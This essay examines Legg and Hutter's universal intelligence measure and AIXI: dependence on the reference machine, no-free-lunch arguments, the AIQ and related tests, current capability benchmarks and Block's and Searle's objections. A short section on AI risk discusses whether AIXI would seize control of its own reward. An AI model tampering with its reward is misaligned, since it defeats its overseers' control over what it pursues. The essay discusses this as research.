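These problems also affect the 2007 formula, despite the differences between the two versions of the measure. Suppose an environment gives a single reward of 1 to any agent whose first action isn't a₁, and nothing to the others. This environment satisfies all of Legg and Hutter's conditions. On a machine built around it by Hibbard's method, AIXI would score less than 2^(−n), while an agent with a different first action would score at least 1/2.

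### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a contrived reference machine. Excluding contrived machines and keeping ordinary ones would remove most of the problem, but it has proved difficult to state a rule that does this.

Markus Müller tried to derive the machines' weights from the machines themselves. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he used the lengths of translation programs to define the probability that one universal machine simulates another. This is like a random walk from machine to machine in which shorter translations are more likely. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, called a stationary distribution, the machines it visited most often could be considered natural, but Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists.

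Hutter had suggested requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translations in both directions, so that nothing with a very short program on one machine needs an extremely long one on the other. They object that someone must still choose the standard machine.

Their figures for translation length also suggest that the rule would exclude some bad machines but not others. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the one that scrambles actions takes up to m extra bits, so a limit of 1,000 bits would exclude versions with keys much longer than that. The dogmatic prior adds only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about 10 when ε is 0.001. In the other direction, the translation must describe the ordinary machine, ε and the chosen policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description. A dogmatic machine can therefore pass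 the test, although holding AIXI to a policy that earns very little would require a much smaller ε and a longer translation.

Legg and Hutter's limit on the reference machine's size would exclude a machine that needed a huge table of AIXI's behaviour, but a small machine can still have a strong bias. Their claim that simple machines give similar rankings needs evidence from several such machines, and the AIQ results come from only one.

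Alexander and Hutter's 2021 work on reward symmetry suggests another kind of restriction. The reference machine must give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which high rewards become low and low ones become high. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both, so it loses in one exactly what it gains in the other and always scores halfway up the scale. No such machine can therefore give a score of 0.999 to an agent that does nothing. The heaven-and-hell construction fails too, because its mirror image sends AIXI to heaven.

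A slightly longer construction still works. Suppose AIXI would go up after a high first reward and down after a low one. One environment could give a high first reward, then send the agent to hell if it goes up and to heaven if it goes down. Its mirror image would give a low first reward, then send the agent to heaven if it goes up and to hell if it goes down. AIXI would make the wrong choice in both.

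Hibbard's suggestion is the most practical. He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that can handle numbers. People already use such languages to describe the physical world, and numbers let an agent recognise that a new situation is close to an old one. In the longer version, Hibbard adds minimum and maximum program lengths so that a few tiny programs can't dominate the score. He accepts that this makes the test environments more like the physical world. In his view, our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we develop by using our minds in that world. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it gives up some of the independence from human concerns that Legg and Hutter wanted.

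### Would it help to let agents train first?

AIXI fails on a bad machine because its starting assumptions are wrong, so one might score agents only after they have had time to learn. Hibbard considers measuring an agent's value at a later round, or the limit that value approaches. He also gives the main objection, that learning quickly is part of intelligence. Ignoring the early rounds would give the same score to an agent that learned a game in ten moves and one that needed ten million.

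Training also can't help an agent that never tries anything new. AIXI with a dogmatic prior could obey for a billion rounds without finding out that the threat was empty. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to this lack of exploration and point to BayesExp, Tor Lattimore's agent, which explores more. Whatever reference machine BayesExp uses, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best still available shrinks to zero in every computable environment.

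That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because "the best still available" depends on what the agent has already done. Once an agent has fallen into hell, the most reward it can still get is zero, so it counts as doing perfectly. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet this standard by walking into traps, and that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

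Training works much better if mistakes are always reversible. In one class of environments, where the agent can always return to any situation, an agent that plans far enough ahead approaches the best possible performance. A tester could use only these environments, but the test would then exclude every decision that can't be undone.

### Comparing agents without weights

Another option is to compare agents without weighting the environments. The simplest such rule ranks one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent is Pareto optimal, a term from economics, if no other agent ranks above it. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

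Their proof starts with any two policies and a history after which they choose different actions. A simple environment can reproduce that history, then give full reward forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and none if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good as the first in every environment. The same argument applies to every pair of policies, so the rule never ranks one above another.

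Alexander instead counts each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, however small the margin, or for a tie. An "ultrafilter" determines which groups of environments are large enough to win. For any group, either it or the group of all other environments wins, but not both. Adding environments to a winning group can't make it lose, and the overlap of two winning groups also wins.

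With a finite number of voters, every rule of this kind makes one voter a dictator. When the voters are infinitely many environments, there are also rules without a dictator, called free ultrafilters. Each one ranks all agents consistently, with any two either tied or in a definite order.

Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can give a concrete example. There are also many of them, and they can rank the same agents differently. Suppose the even-numbered environments in a list all reward alternating and the odd-numbered ones all reward repeating. Under some free ultrafilters, the even-numbered environments determine the ranking, so an agent that alternates ranks above one that repeats. Under others, the order is reversed. Alexander calls the choice of ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter". It is as arbitrary as the choice of a reference machine, but a tester can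 at least publish a description of the machine.

### Is a general measure possible at all?

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. Edmonds, a critic to whom Legg and Hutter reply, argued that this makes universal intelligence impossible.

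Hibbard proved a similar result for agents and later published it in the journal article *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011). He considers environments with a finite number of internal states, none of which occurs twice. If all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent's score equals the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 when the only rewards are 0 and 1.

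The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a particular action in a particular state with another that is identical except that it gives 0 there. The agent can visit that state only once, and the two environments are indistinguishable up to that point. Its past experience therefore contains no information about which reward it will get, and the rewards average out.

Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to Υ because they don't give all environments equal weight. They allow that a more general theorem might limit how intelligent a computable agent can be, but knew of none. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) make a related argument about learning to classify examples. They defend a universal bias towards structured problems, those whose data a short program can compress, and argue that this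 bias lets one algorithm succeed in all interesting domains.

The reply is correct but incomplete. An agent can learn only if some environments count for more than others, but unequal weights are not enough. Hibbard wondered in 2008 whether a reference machine could give all agents nearly the same score. Leike and Hutter's first construction gives every agent with a finite lifetime the same score, even though it weights programs by their length, as Occam's razor seems to require. Υ can distinguish between agents only if the weights favour environments with patterns that agents can use, and whether they do depends on the reference machine.

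### The dispute over Occam's razor

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments. But they reject using Occam's razor to weight those environments. They consider "simplicity" vague, and note that people interpret it very differently and that superintelligent machines might too. They also know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and point out that the universe contains cells, families and nations as well as elementary particles.

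Dominitz and Manski distinguish this belief from a more modest use of simplicity in machine learning. A researcher may prefer simple models because they need less computing power or tend to predict new data better, but neither reason implies that the simplest model is true.

Legg and Hutter can answer part of this. Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity exactly once a reference machine is chosen, though people can still disagree about what is simple because the answer depends on the machine. Legg and Hutter can also say that they are describing intelligent behaviour, not the universe, and that IQ tests reward the use of Occam's razor. But this shows only that intelligent people favour some simple patterns, not that they use program length on any particular machine.

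There is also a mathematical reason to favour simplicity. The weights have a finite total, so any weighting must give very little weight to each sufficiently complex environment. But this doesn't determine which of the simpler environments should get the most weight.

Hibbard raised a different doubt, about how Υ uses Occam's razor, although the reviewers of his 2009 paper discouraged it. The razor is a rule for choosing answers, so an agent that prefers the shortest explanation of its experience is using it as intended. Υ applies the razor to questions, giving the most weight to environments with the shortest programs even though longer programs pose harder problems. In the longer version of his paper, Hibbard also considers the reply that short programs are more likely to arise by chance, and that someone measuring intelligence may want to weight problems by how likely they are to occur.

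Dominitz and Manski point out that Υ is an example of Bayesian decision theory, which averages results over a set of possibilities using subjective probabilities. Other rules need no probabilities. The maximin rule judges a choice by its worst possible result. The minimax-regret rule judges it by the most it could fall short of the best choice for the situation.

Maximin and minimax regret could replace the weights in Υ only if the range of environments were narrower. Under maximin, every agent would score zero, because one of the environments never gives a reward. Under minimax regret, every agent would have regret arbitrarily close to 1 in some environment. For example, some environments give a reward of 1 only for one particular sequence of 20 opening moves. With two actions there are more than a million such sequences, so for any agent there is one that it has less than a one-in-a-million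 chance of playing. Longer sequences bring the regret as close to 1 as one likes.

Dominitz and Manski would not apply these rules to every computable environment. They think much of intelligence is working out which possibilities are realistic, without ignoring real ones or taking absurd ones seriously. They admit that this moves the vagueness into the word "realistic". Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula includes every computable environment and uses weights to set how much each one counts, whereas Dominitz and Manski would expect an intelligent agent to narrow down the possibilities using theory and evidence.

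### Which claims about risk survive?

Many arguments about AI risk use only Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect them. Claims that use the formula or AIXI need more care because the choice can affect them.

AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible only relative to a particular reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence". Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the endpoint of a scale that runs through AGI and ASI, but each reference machine gives a different scale with a different AIXI at the end. In principle, an AI system could move up one scale while moving down another. One can still call a new system more intelligent than an old one if it scores higher on every machine that seems reasonable, which is most plausible when the new system is better at nearly everything.

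The claim that AIXI would seize control of its reward also depends on the reference machine. If the machine has a dogmatic prior for a computable policy that never tampers with the reward and can always expect to earn a reasonable amount, AIXI would follow that policy. So maximal Υ alone doesn't imply tampering. Cohen and colleagues allow for this, because they assume that the agent has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.

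The dogmatic prior wouldn't be much use as a safety measure. The designers would need a complete safe policy before they could build the prior, and AIXI would then only copy that policy, so they could run the policy directly instead.

The choice of reference machine also affects the weak version of the orthogonality thesis, because the argument for it relied on giving a tiny weight to a detailed history of life on Earth. That history could have a large weight on a machine with a description of Earth built in. An agent that computed digits of pi instead of collecting reward would then lose much of its score.

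Using Υ to indicate danger therefore involves a trade-off. If the reference machine strongly favours environments like the real world, a high score is evidence that an agent could achieve a lot there, at least when it is rewarded for doing so. But the measure is then no longer neutral between environments, and its results depend on how well the person who chose the machine understood the real world.

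## Can the measure be turned into a test?

Researchers can estimate something close to Υ, but only by changing parts of the formula. The best-known test of this kind, AIQ, ranks simple learning programs in roughly the order its designers expected. When 20 people took a related test, they scored about the same as a basic learning algorithm. The main measures of AI capability today use tasks that people have chosen.

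### Why the definition is not a test

To calculate Υ directly, a tester would need the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can compute. There are also infinitely many environments, so the tester could try only a sample. Some programs in the sample would never send the next observation, and the tester couldn't always tell these from slow ones.

Even a program that runs smoothly might not belong in the sum, because its total reward could stay within the limit of 1 for a million rounds and then exceed it. The tester has no general way of knowing in advance whether this will happen.

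Legg and Hutter accept that Υ is a definition and not a practical test, and they defend this with an analogy to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence Martin-Löf random if it has no significant regularity, meaning no program can compress it much. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people check for many, and a sequence that passes may still have a deeper pattern the checks missed.

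If randomness were defined as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random by definition. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define a concept as strongly and cleanly as possible, and then keep improving the tests for it.

The analogy is imperfect because Υ depends on the reference machine and Martin-Löf randomness doesn't. Changing machines alters the complexity of any part of a sequence by at most a fixed number of bits, and the definition of randomness allows for that. Better randomness tests therefore all approach the same target, but two testers who kept improving their estimates of Υ on different machines could end up ranking agents differently.

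Legg and Hutter also suggest replacing K with a computable measure, such as Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps therefore has a Kt of about 40. Once a tester has found a program with a Kt of 40, any program with a lower Kt must be shorter than 40 bits and finish within 2^40 steps, so the search is finite. Legg and Hutter find it intuitively reasonable to count running time, because people wouldn't usually call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

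The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998, already used a version of this idea. People taking it continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave sensible results with humans. They mainly criticize it for having people predict but not act, so it can't measure how well anyone explores or plans.

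Calculating complexity this way is also very slow. For a program of only 15 symbols, the C-test required running more than 2 trillion programs.

### How AIQ works

Legg and Joel Veness avoid calculating complexity at all. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, which they describe in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, works as follows:

1. Generate a program at random, symbol by symbol, until it ends.
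2. Remove pointless code, such as an instruction to add 1 followed by an instruction to subtract 1. Discard any program that doesn't both read input and write output.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of rounds. Discard the program if it needs more than 1,000 steps of computation in any round.
4. Record the agent's average reward, on a scale from −100 to +100.
5. Run the program again with all rewards multiplied by −1.
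6. Repeat with thousands of programs and average the results.

If pᵢ is the i-th of N sampled programs and V̂ is the agent's measured reward, the estimate is

Υ̂(π) = (1/N) × Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

The formula has no 2^(−length) weight because the sampling already applies it. A program's chance of being sampled equals its weight, so in a sample of 12,800 programs the tester should expect about 400 copies of a particular 5-bit program and 100 of a particular 7-bit one. A plain average therefore counts the shorter program four times as much, and applying the weight again would raise that to 16 times.

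This isn't quite the original weighting, because the tester samples programs and several programs can produce the same environment. If one 5-bit program and two 7-bit programs all produce the alternation game, the game's weight is 1/32 + 2/128, or 3/64, instead of 1/32. The shortest program still contributes the most. A disadvantage is that the tester never learns how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that produces it.

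The reference machine is a version of BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. BF has eight one-character instructions, which move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number at the pointer, read a number, write a number, and begin or end a loop. Legg and Veness chose BF partly because random programs are easy to generate in it. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.

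In each round, the program receives the agent's latest action and a history of earlier ones. The first number it writes becomes the reward and the second becomes the observation. In the standard version, numbers run from 0 to 4 and wrap around at either end.

A program of two instructions can read the agent's action and write it back as the reward, so that action 4 earns +100 and action 0 earns −100. A program of twelve instructions can subtract one of the last two actions from the other, which gives full reward to an agent that cycles through the actions in order. An agent that only records the average reward for each action can master the first game but not the second.

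Running every program both normally and with its rewards reversed gives the scale a natural zero, because any agent that ignores its rewards, including one that acts at random, should score zero overall. In the two-instruction game, an agent that always chooses 4 earns +100 in one version and −100 in the other, so it averages zero. An agent that learns from reward finds action 4 in one version and action 0 in the other, and earns nearly +100 in both.

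The top of the scale is less clear. If a program's rewards don't depend on what the agent does, the two versions cancel out and every agent scores zero on that program. Even a perfect agent would therefore score below 100, by an unknown amount.

The limit of 1,000 steps removes programs that never finish, but it also removes any environment that needs a long calculation, however short its program. About 90 percent of programs stay within the limit, partly because Legg and Veness end a round as soon as a program tries to write more output than it should. They dropped the rule that total reward can't exceed 1. They count every round equally, because discounting would give the least weight to later rounds, when an agent has probably learned the most.

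A precise score requires many runs, so Legg and Veness used several methods to get more information from each one. They sorted programs into groups and took more samples from the groups where results varied most, which made the test about four times as efficient. This cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40 percent of the sample to 20 percent, although the final calculation restores their proper weight. When comparing two agents, they could use the same programs for both, so that neither got an easier sample by chance.

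### What AIQ found

Legg and Veness tested six agents. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents finished in the following order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Acts at random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation |
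| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, and adjusts how fast it learns |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

The Random agent scored zero, as intended. Every other agent except MC-AIXI was tested on 10,000 programs at each episode length. MC-AIXI was tested on a smaller sample because it needed much more computing power.

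All the learning agents scored lower in shorter episodes because they had less time to learn. Their order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which lost its lead. Legg and Veness think its complex model of the world is slow to learn but the most powerful in the end. They tried to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short runs but failed. So which agent ranks as most intelligent depends on the number of rounds, which the tester has to choose. Legg and Hutter avoided that choice by letting each environment set its own schedule of rewards.

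Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's ability in two separate ways, by changing the number of futures it simulated and the length of its memory for recent events. With 50,000 rounds per program, simulating more futures consistently raised its score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

Legg and Veness then changed the reference machine in small ways. They tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, used more numbers for each observation, swapped the order of the reward and the observation, and raised the computation limit. They also tried discounting, which had much the same effect as shorter episodes. Larger ranges of actions and observations slowed learning, but they report no important change in the results.

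The sample of 200,000 valid BF programs also bears on the complaint that tiny environments dominate Υ. A significant share of the programs had 20 symbols or more. Programs with fewer than 5 symbols produced dull environments, while Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments produced by programs with about 30. In this language, at least, an agent can't earn its whole score from trivial environments, although an environment that people can't understand may still be easy to solve.

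### What one reference machine can show

Legg and Veness believed that a fairly simple and natural reference machine would give sensible results. They admit that they tried only one, BF, but it was also their first choice, which gives them hope that it isn't special.

This is weak evidence. If half of all simple machines gave absurd rankings, a first attempt would still succeed half the time. All the modified versions had the same basic instructions, so most of the same patterns remained easy to write. Legg and Veness point out that a language with built-in lists or logical rules would favour different environments. Their results show that at least one simple machine can produce a sensible ranking, but not that two different machines would agree.

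A "sensible" ranking here also means one the researchers expected. Four of the six agents form a series, each roughly a refinement of the one before. It is reassuring that the refinements helped, but the test would be more informative if it correctly settled a case where experts disagreed.

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with newly generated programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) reports his early results, which mostly agree with the original ones. The best scores for Freq and the three Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than the original in episodes of 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower in episodes of 100,000. Vadinský didn't know the exact MC-AIXI settings that Legg and Veness had used.

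Changing the number of symbols changed the agents' ranking from the original, and all of them except Freq scored lower when they had more actions to choose from. MC-AIXI's score fell the most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-symbol version too closely. If so, the change in ranking reflects how the researchers set up the agents as well as how the agents learn.

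MC-AIXI's scores depended heavily on its settings. Vadinský tested 840 versions, which averaged 47.5 points with 100,000 rounds. Versions that planned only one round ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five rounds ahead averaged 49.5. When he grouped the versions by their settings, the group averages ranged from about 27 to 52. More memory doesn't always raise a score, even after 100,000 rounds. In the highest-scoring part of the analysis, versions with the shortest memory averaged 51.9 and those with longer memories averaged 50.0.

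An AIQ score therefore belongs to one version of an agent, and a fair comparison requires a computationally demanding search for each agent's best settings. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its own settings. Because the differences between agents are small, he suggests that the test may not be complex enough. Even so, in his survey of the alternatives, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (2018), he judged AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence then available.

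More recent work has applied the test to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared two such methods, VPG and PPO, with ordinary Q-learning. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed greatly when they were trained less. Q-learning started better, and PPO learned faster than VPG, as previous research would suggest.

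Vadinský and Zeman take this as a sign that AIQ is useful. The similar maximum scores could also mean that the test makes little use of neural networks' strengths. In the five-symbol version, an observation is normally one of five numbers, so a small table can hold everything the agent sees, and a network's ability to interpret complicated images would not help.

### A test that adjusts to whoever takes it

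A fixed sample of environments is inefficient when agents differ greatly in ability, because a very capable agent will master all the easy ones and a weak agent will fail all the hard ones. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposes an "anytime" test that adapts to the level of the person, animal or machine taking it. The tester can stop at any point and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test continues.

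Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test gives complex environments more weight than Υ does, and replaces Υ's uncomputable measure of complexity with a computable one. Some versions also take account of speed, which has no effect on Υ. The two researchers want to test very slow and very fast systems on the same scale, so they have to decide how time should affect the score.

They also restrict the environments. Each must respond immediately to what the agent does, since a short test has no time for rewards that take a million rounds to arrive. An agent acting at random must have an expected reward of zero, a condition later used in AIQ. The agent's actions must also keep affecting its rewards. This rules out heaven-and-hell environments, so the test can't show whether an agent would avoid irreversible mistakes.

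### Humans against a simple algorithm

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a simplified version of the test to directly compare 20 students and staff from a university department with the Q-learning algorithm. This version did not adapt to the player or take speed into account.

Each test consisted of seven games in which the player moved between cells connected by one-way links. The first game had three cells and the last had nine. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the same cells. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, on a scale from −1 to +1. Both repeated the same sequence of moves, and the player had to work out which was which. The best approach was to learn the sequence and use it to collect Good's rewards while avoiding Evil's.

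Each game lasted 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350, so that a person could finish them all in about 20 minutes. To avoid giving people hints, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues showed them coloured squares and neutral symbols, and did not, for example, mark Evil with a skull and crossbones. Q-learning received the same information in a form it could process.

The researchers generated 20 different tests and gave each to one person and to Q-learning. The expected average reward for random play was zero.

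| Player | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 |

The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), but with only 20 people, this doesn't prove that humans and Q-learning are equal. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning to a lead of about 0.05 for humans, so a large human advantage on this test is unlikely.

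Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated the complexity of each game by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed. Both humans and Q-learning did worse when the sequence was harder to compress. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for humans, so complexity accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in Q-learning's results and 7 percent in humans'. The correlation may be weaker for humans because they remembered earlier games, while Q-learning started each one from scratch.

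Q-learning had some advantages, including settings that the researchers had chosen by trying 400 combinations on similar games, each in 1,000 practice sessions. But the researchers doubt that longer or harder games would have favoured people. The human players already found some patterns very difficult, and Q-learning usually needs many rounds to learn well.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues consider Q-learning a fairly unintelligent algorithm, so they conclude that the test isn't general enough, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowing the right answer beforehand. Legg and Hutter had warned that people might score no higher than some learning algorithms on Υ itself. A defender of the measure could accept the result and say that people are not very good at finding patterns in meaningless symbols.

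The experiment can't settle that dispute because its games were a narrow sample of all computable environments. Good and Evil followed fixed sequences regardless of what the player did, and the game generator couldn't produce every computable environment. Legg and Veness suspect that the simple random patterns in these games suit algorithms better than people.

The result is a reason not to assume that a test will work across different kinds of agent. IQ tests work well for humans, and AIQ gives plausible results for simple programs, but a test can work within each group and still fail to compare humans with programs. If a machine reached the average human score on the Good and Evil games, that would not show that it could compete with people at anything else.

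A later paper, *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2012), continued this work and describes the project's aim as a formal test that is practical for a wide range of subjects.

### How researchers measure capability now

Most measures of current AI systems start with tasks that matter to people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the system's 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

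METR chooses the tasks, decides how to combine them, and measures difficulty by human working time instead of program length. Unlike Υ, the result has a familiar unit and no built-in maximum. But it applies to particular kinds of work, and a time horizon of several hours in programming doesn't imply the same in law or medicine.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers a broader range by combining results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI systems. A statistical model estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so Epoch can compare two systems that haven't taken all the same tests. The model also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. People still decide which benchmarks to include, but they don't set all the weights by hand. In Υ, the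 weights are fixed before anyone tests an agent, so they don't depend on the results.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult. It divides cognitive ability into ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, and speed. The areas come from a psychological theory of human abilities, which Legg and Hutter deliberately avoided using. Each area counts for 10 percent, a weighting that Hendrycks and colleagues chose themselves. A system that matched the adult standard in every area would score 100 percent, so the scale can't show how far a superintelligence would exceed that standard.

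These measures also test what a system can do after training, including what it already knows, whereas Υ and AIQ count the reward an agent collects while it learns. For someone assessing risk, a system's performance on real programming or security tasks is more direct evidence of what it could do in the world. However, the results depend on which tasks the designers thought of and how much each task counts.

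Pereyda (2025) tries to reduce this problem with a framework called the Artificial Intelligence Quotient, which is different from Legg and Veness's test of the same initials. The framework estimates how complex a benchmark's subject areas are and how similar they are to each other, so that a designer can avoid giving too much weight to several versions of the same skill.

A language model could in principle take Legg and Veness's test by reading the numbers from each environment and replying with an action. Their main experiment used 10,000 programs with 100,000 rounds each, so a test of that size would require about a billion decisions. A smaller test would require fewer, but with fewer programs the score would be less precise, and with fewer rounds it would mainly reflect the early stages of learning. Comparing the result with the original agents' scores would also raise the same problem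 as comparing a language model with AIXI, since only the language model would have prior training.

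## Is a high score what people mean by intelligence?

A high Υ score matches one common idea of intelligence, success at many unfamiliar tasks, but leaves out others. The score doesn't depend on whether an agent understands anything, how much computation it uses or how much knowledge its designers built in. The formula also treats the agent as separate from the world, so nothing can damage it or switch it off. Someone assessing risk can usually set aside the question of understanding, but can't ignore that a real machine is part of the world it acts on.

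### Performance without thought

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without thinking. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that match the whole exchange so far and picks again.

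Block concludes that the machine would pass Turing's test with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list would contain 10^1500 conversations by his rough estimate, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If intelligence simply meant the ability to reply sensibly, a machine that replied sensibly without thinking could not exist even in theory.

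In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) makes a similar argument about understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he answers questions in Chinese so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese, and he argues that a computer following the same rules would understand no more than he does.

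A common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules and the paper, does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Searle goes further than Block, who accepts that a machine could be intelligent if it had the right kind of internal processing, such as general methods for learning and solving problems. Searle holds that no program is enough for understanding.

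### A table that scores almost as high as AIXI

Block's argument applies directly to Υ. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that for any agent, some computable policy has a score arbitrarily close to that agent's. The policy can be a finite table that copies the agent's actions for the first k rounds and then repeats one arbitrary action forever. Because later rewards are discounted, rewards after round k barely affect the score if k is large enough.

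With a discount rate of 0.95, for example, the rewards after round 90 make up less than 1 percent of the possible total. A table of AIXI's first 90 actions would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. If the environment had only two possible responses in each round, the table would need about 10^27 entries.

A table can also come close to the top score under the 2007 formula, which limits the total reward instead of discounting it. Nearly all of an agent's expected reward must therefore arrive within some finite number of rounds. If each round has finitely many possible observations and rewards, a table that covers those rounds loses almost none of that reward.

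The theorem doesn't show how to write the table. Someone would first have to know what AIXI would do, which no program can compute in general. Like Block's machine, the table would contain the results of thinking done elsewhere.

Legg and Hutter wondered in their article whether there might be an upper limit on the scores of machines that people could build. If humans scored above it, they wrote, this would prove that human thought has an uncomputable element, perhaps consciousness. Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out such a gap between computable agents and the top score. Machines of a practical size might still have a lower limit, but a human score above that limit would not show that human thought was uncomputable.

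### The reply that only performance matters

Legg and Hutter describe their approach as "unabashedly functional". An agent with a very high Υ score can succeed in a huge range of environments, and they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They answer Searle similarly, saying that Υ already measures understanding in part if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation. If it never affects performance, they don't know how to define it, and it has no practical importance for their purpose. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that such things exist.

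This dispute is partly about two uses of the word "intelligence". Block says he means having thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter want a scale for comparing agents. Someone could accept Block's conclusion about thought and still use Υ to compare performance, as long as they didn't claim that a high score proves an agent has a mind.

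Other writers reject Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept after being given some. On that definition, a system that relies heavily on memorised answers can count as intelligent if its outputs fit the concept.

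For most arguments about AI risk, Legg and Hutter's reply is enough. A program that breaks into a power company's network does the same damage whether or not it understands what electricity is. Searle's argument doesn't show that such a program would be less dangerous, because the man in his Chinese room gives the same answers as a native speaker without understanding the language.

Even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to study how a system works, because it helps predict what the system will do next. The table in the earlier example behaves exactly like AIXI for 90 rounds, but in round 91 it may start repeating a useless action. A tester who stopped after 80 rounds couldn't tell the two apart from their behaviour, but anyone who looked inside could. The full Υ score would include any rewards lost after round 90, but a real test has a limited number of rounds and could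 miss them.

A related complaint is that a behavioural definition doesn't explain what makes an agent succeed. R. R. Gudwin, one of the AI researchers Legg and Hutter quote, would examine a system's architecture and processes as well as its behaviour. A definition based on abilities such as memory, abstraction and planning would let researchers ask whether more intelligence always leads to more success, which is true by definition under Υ.

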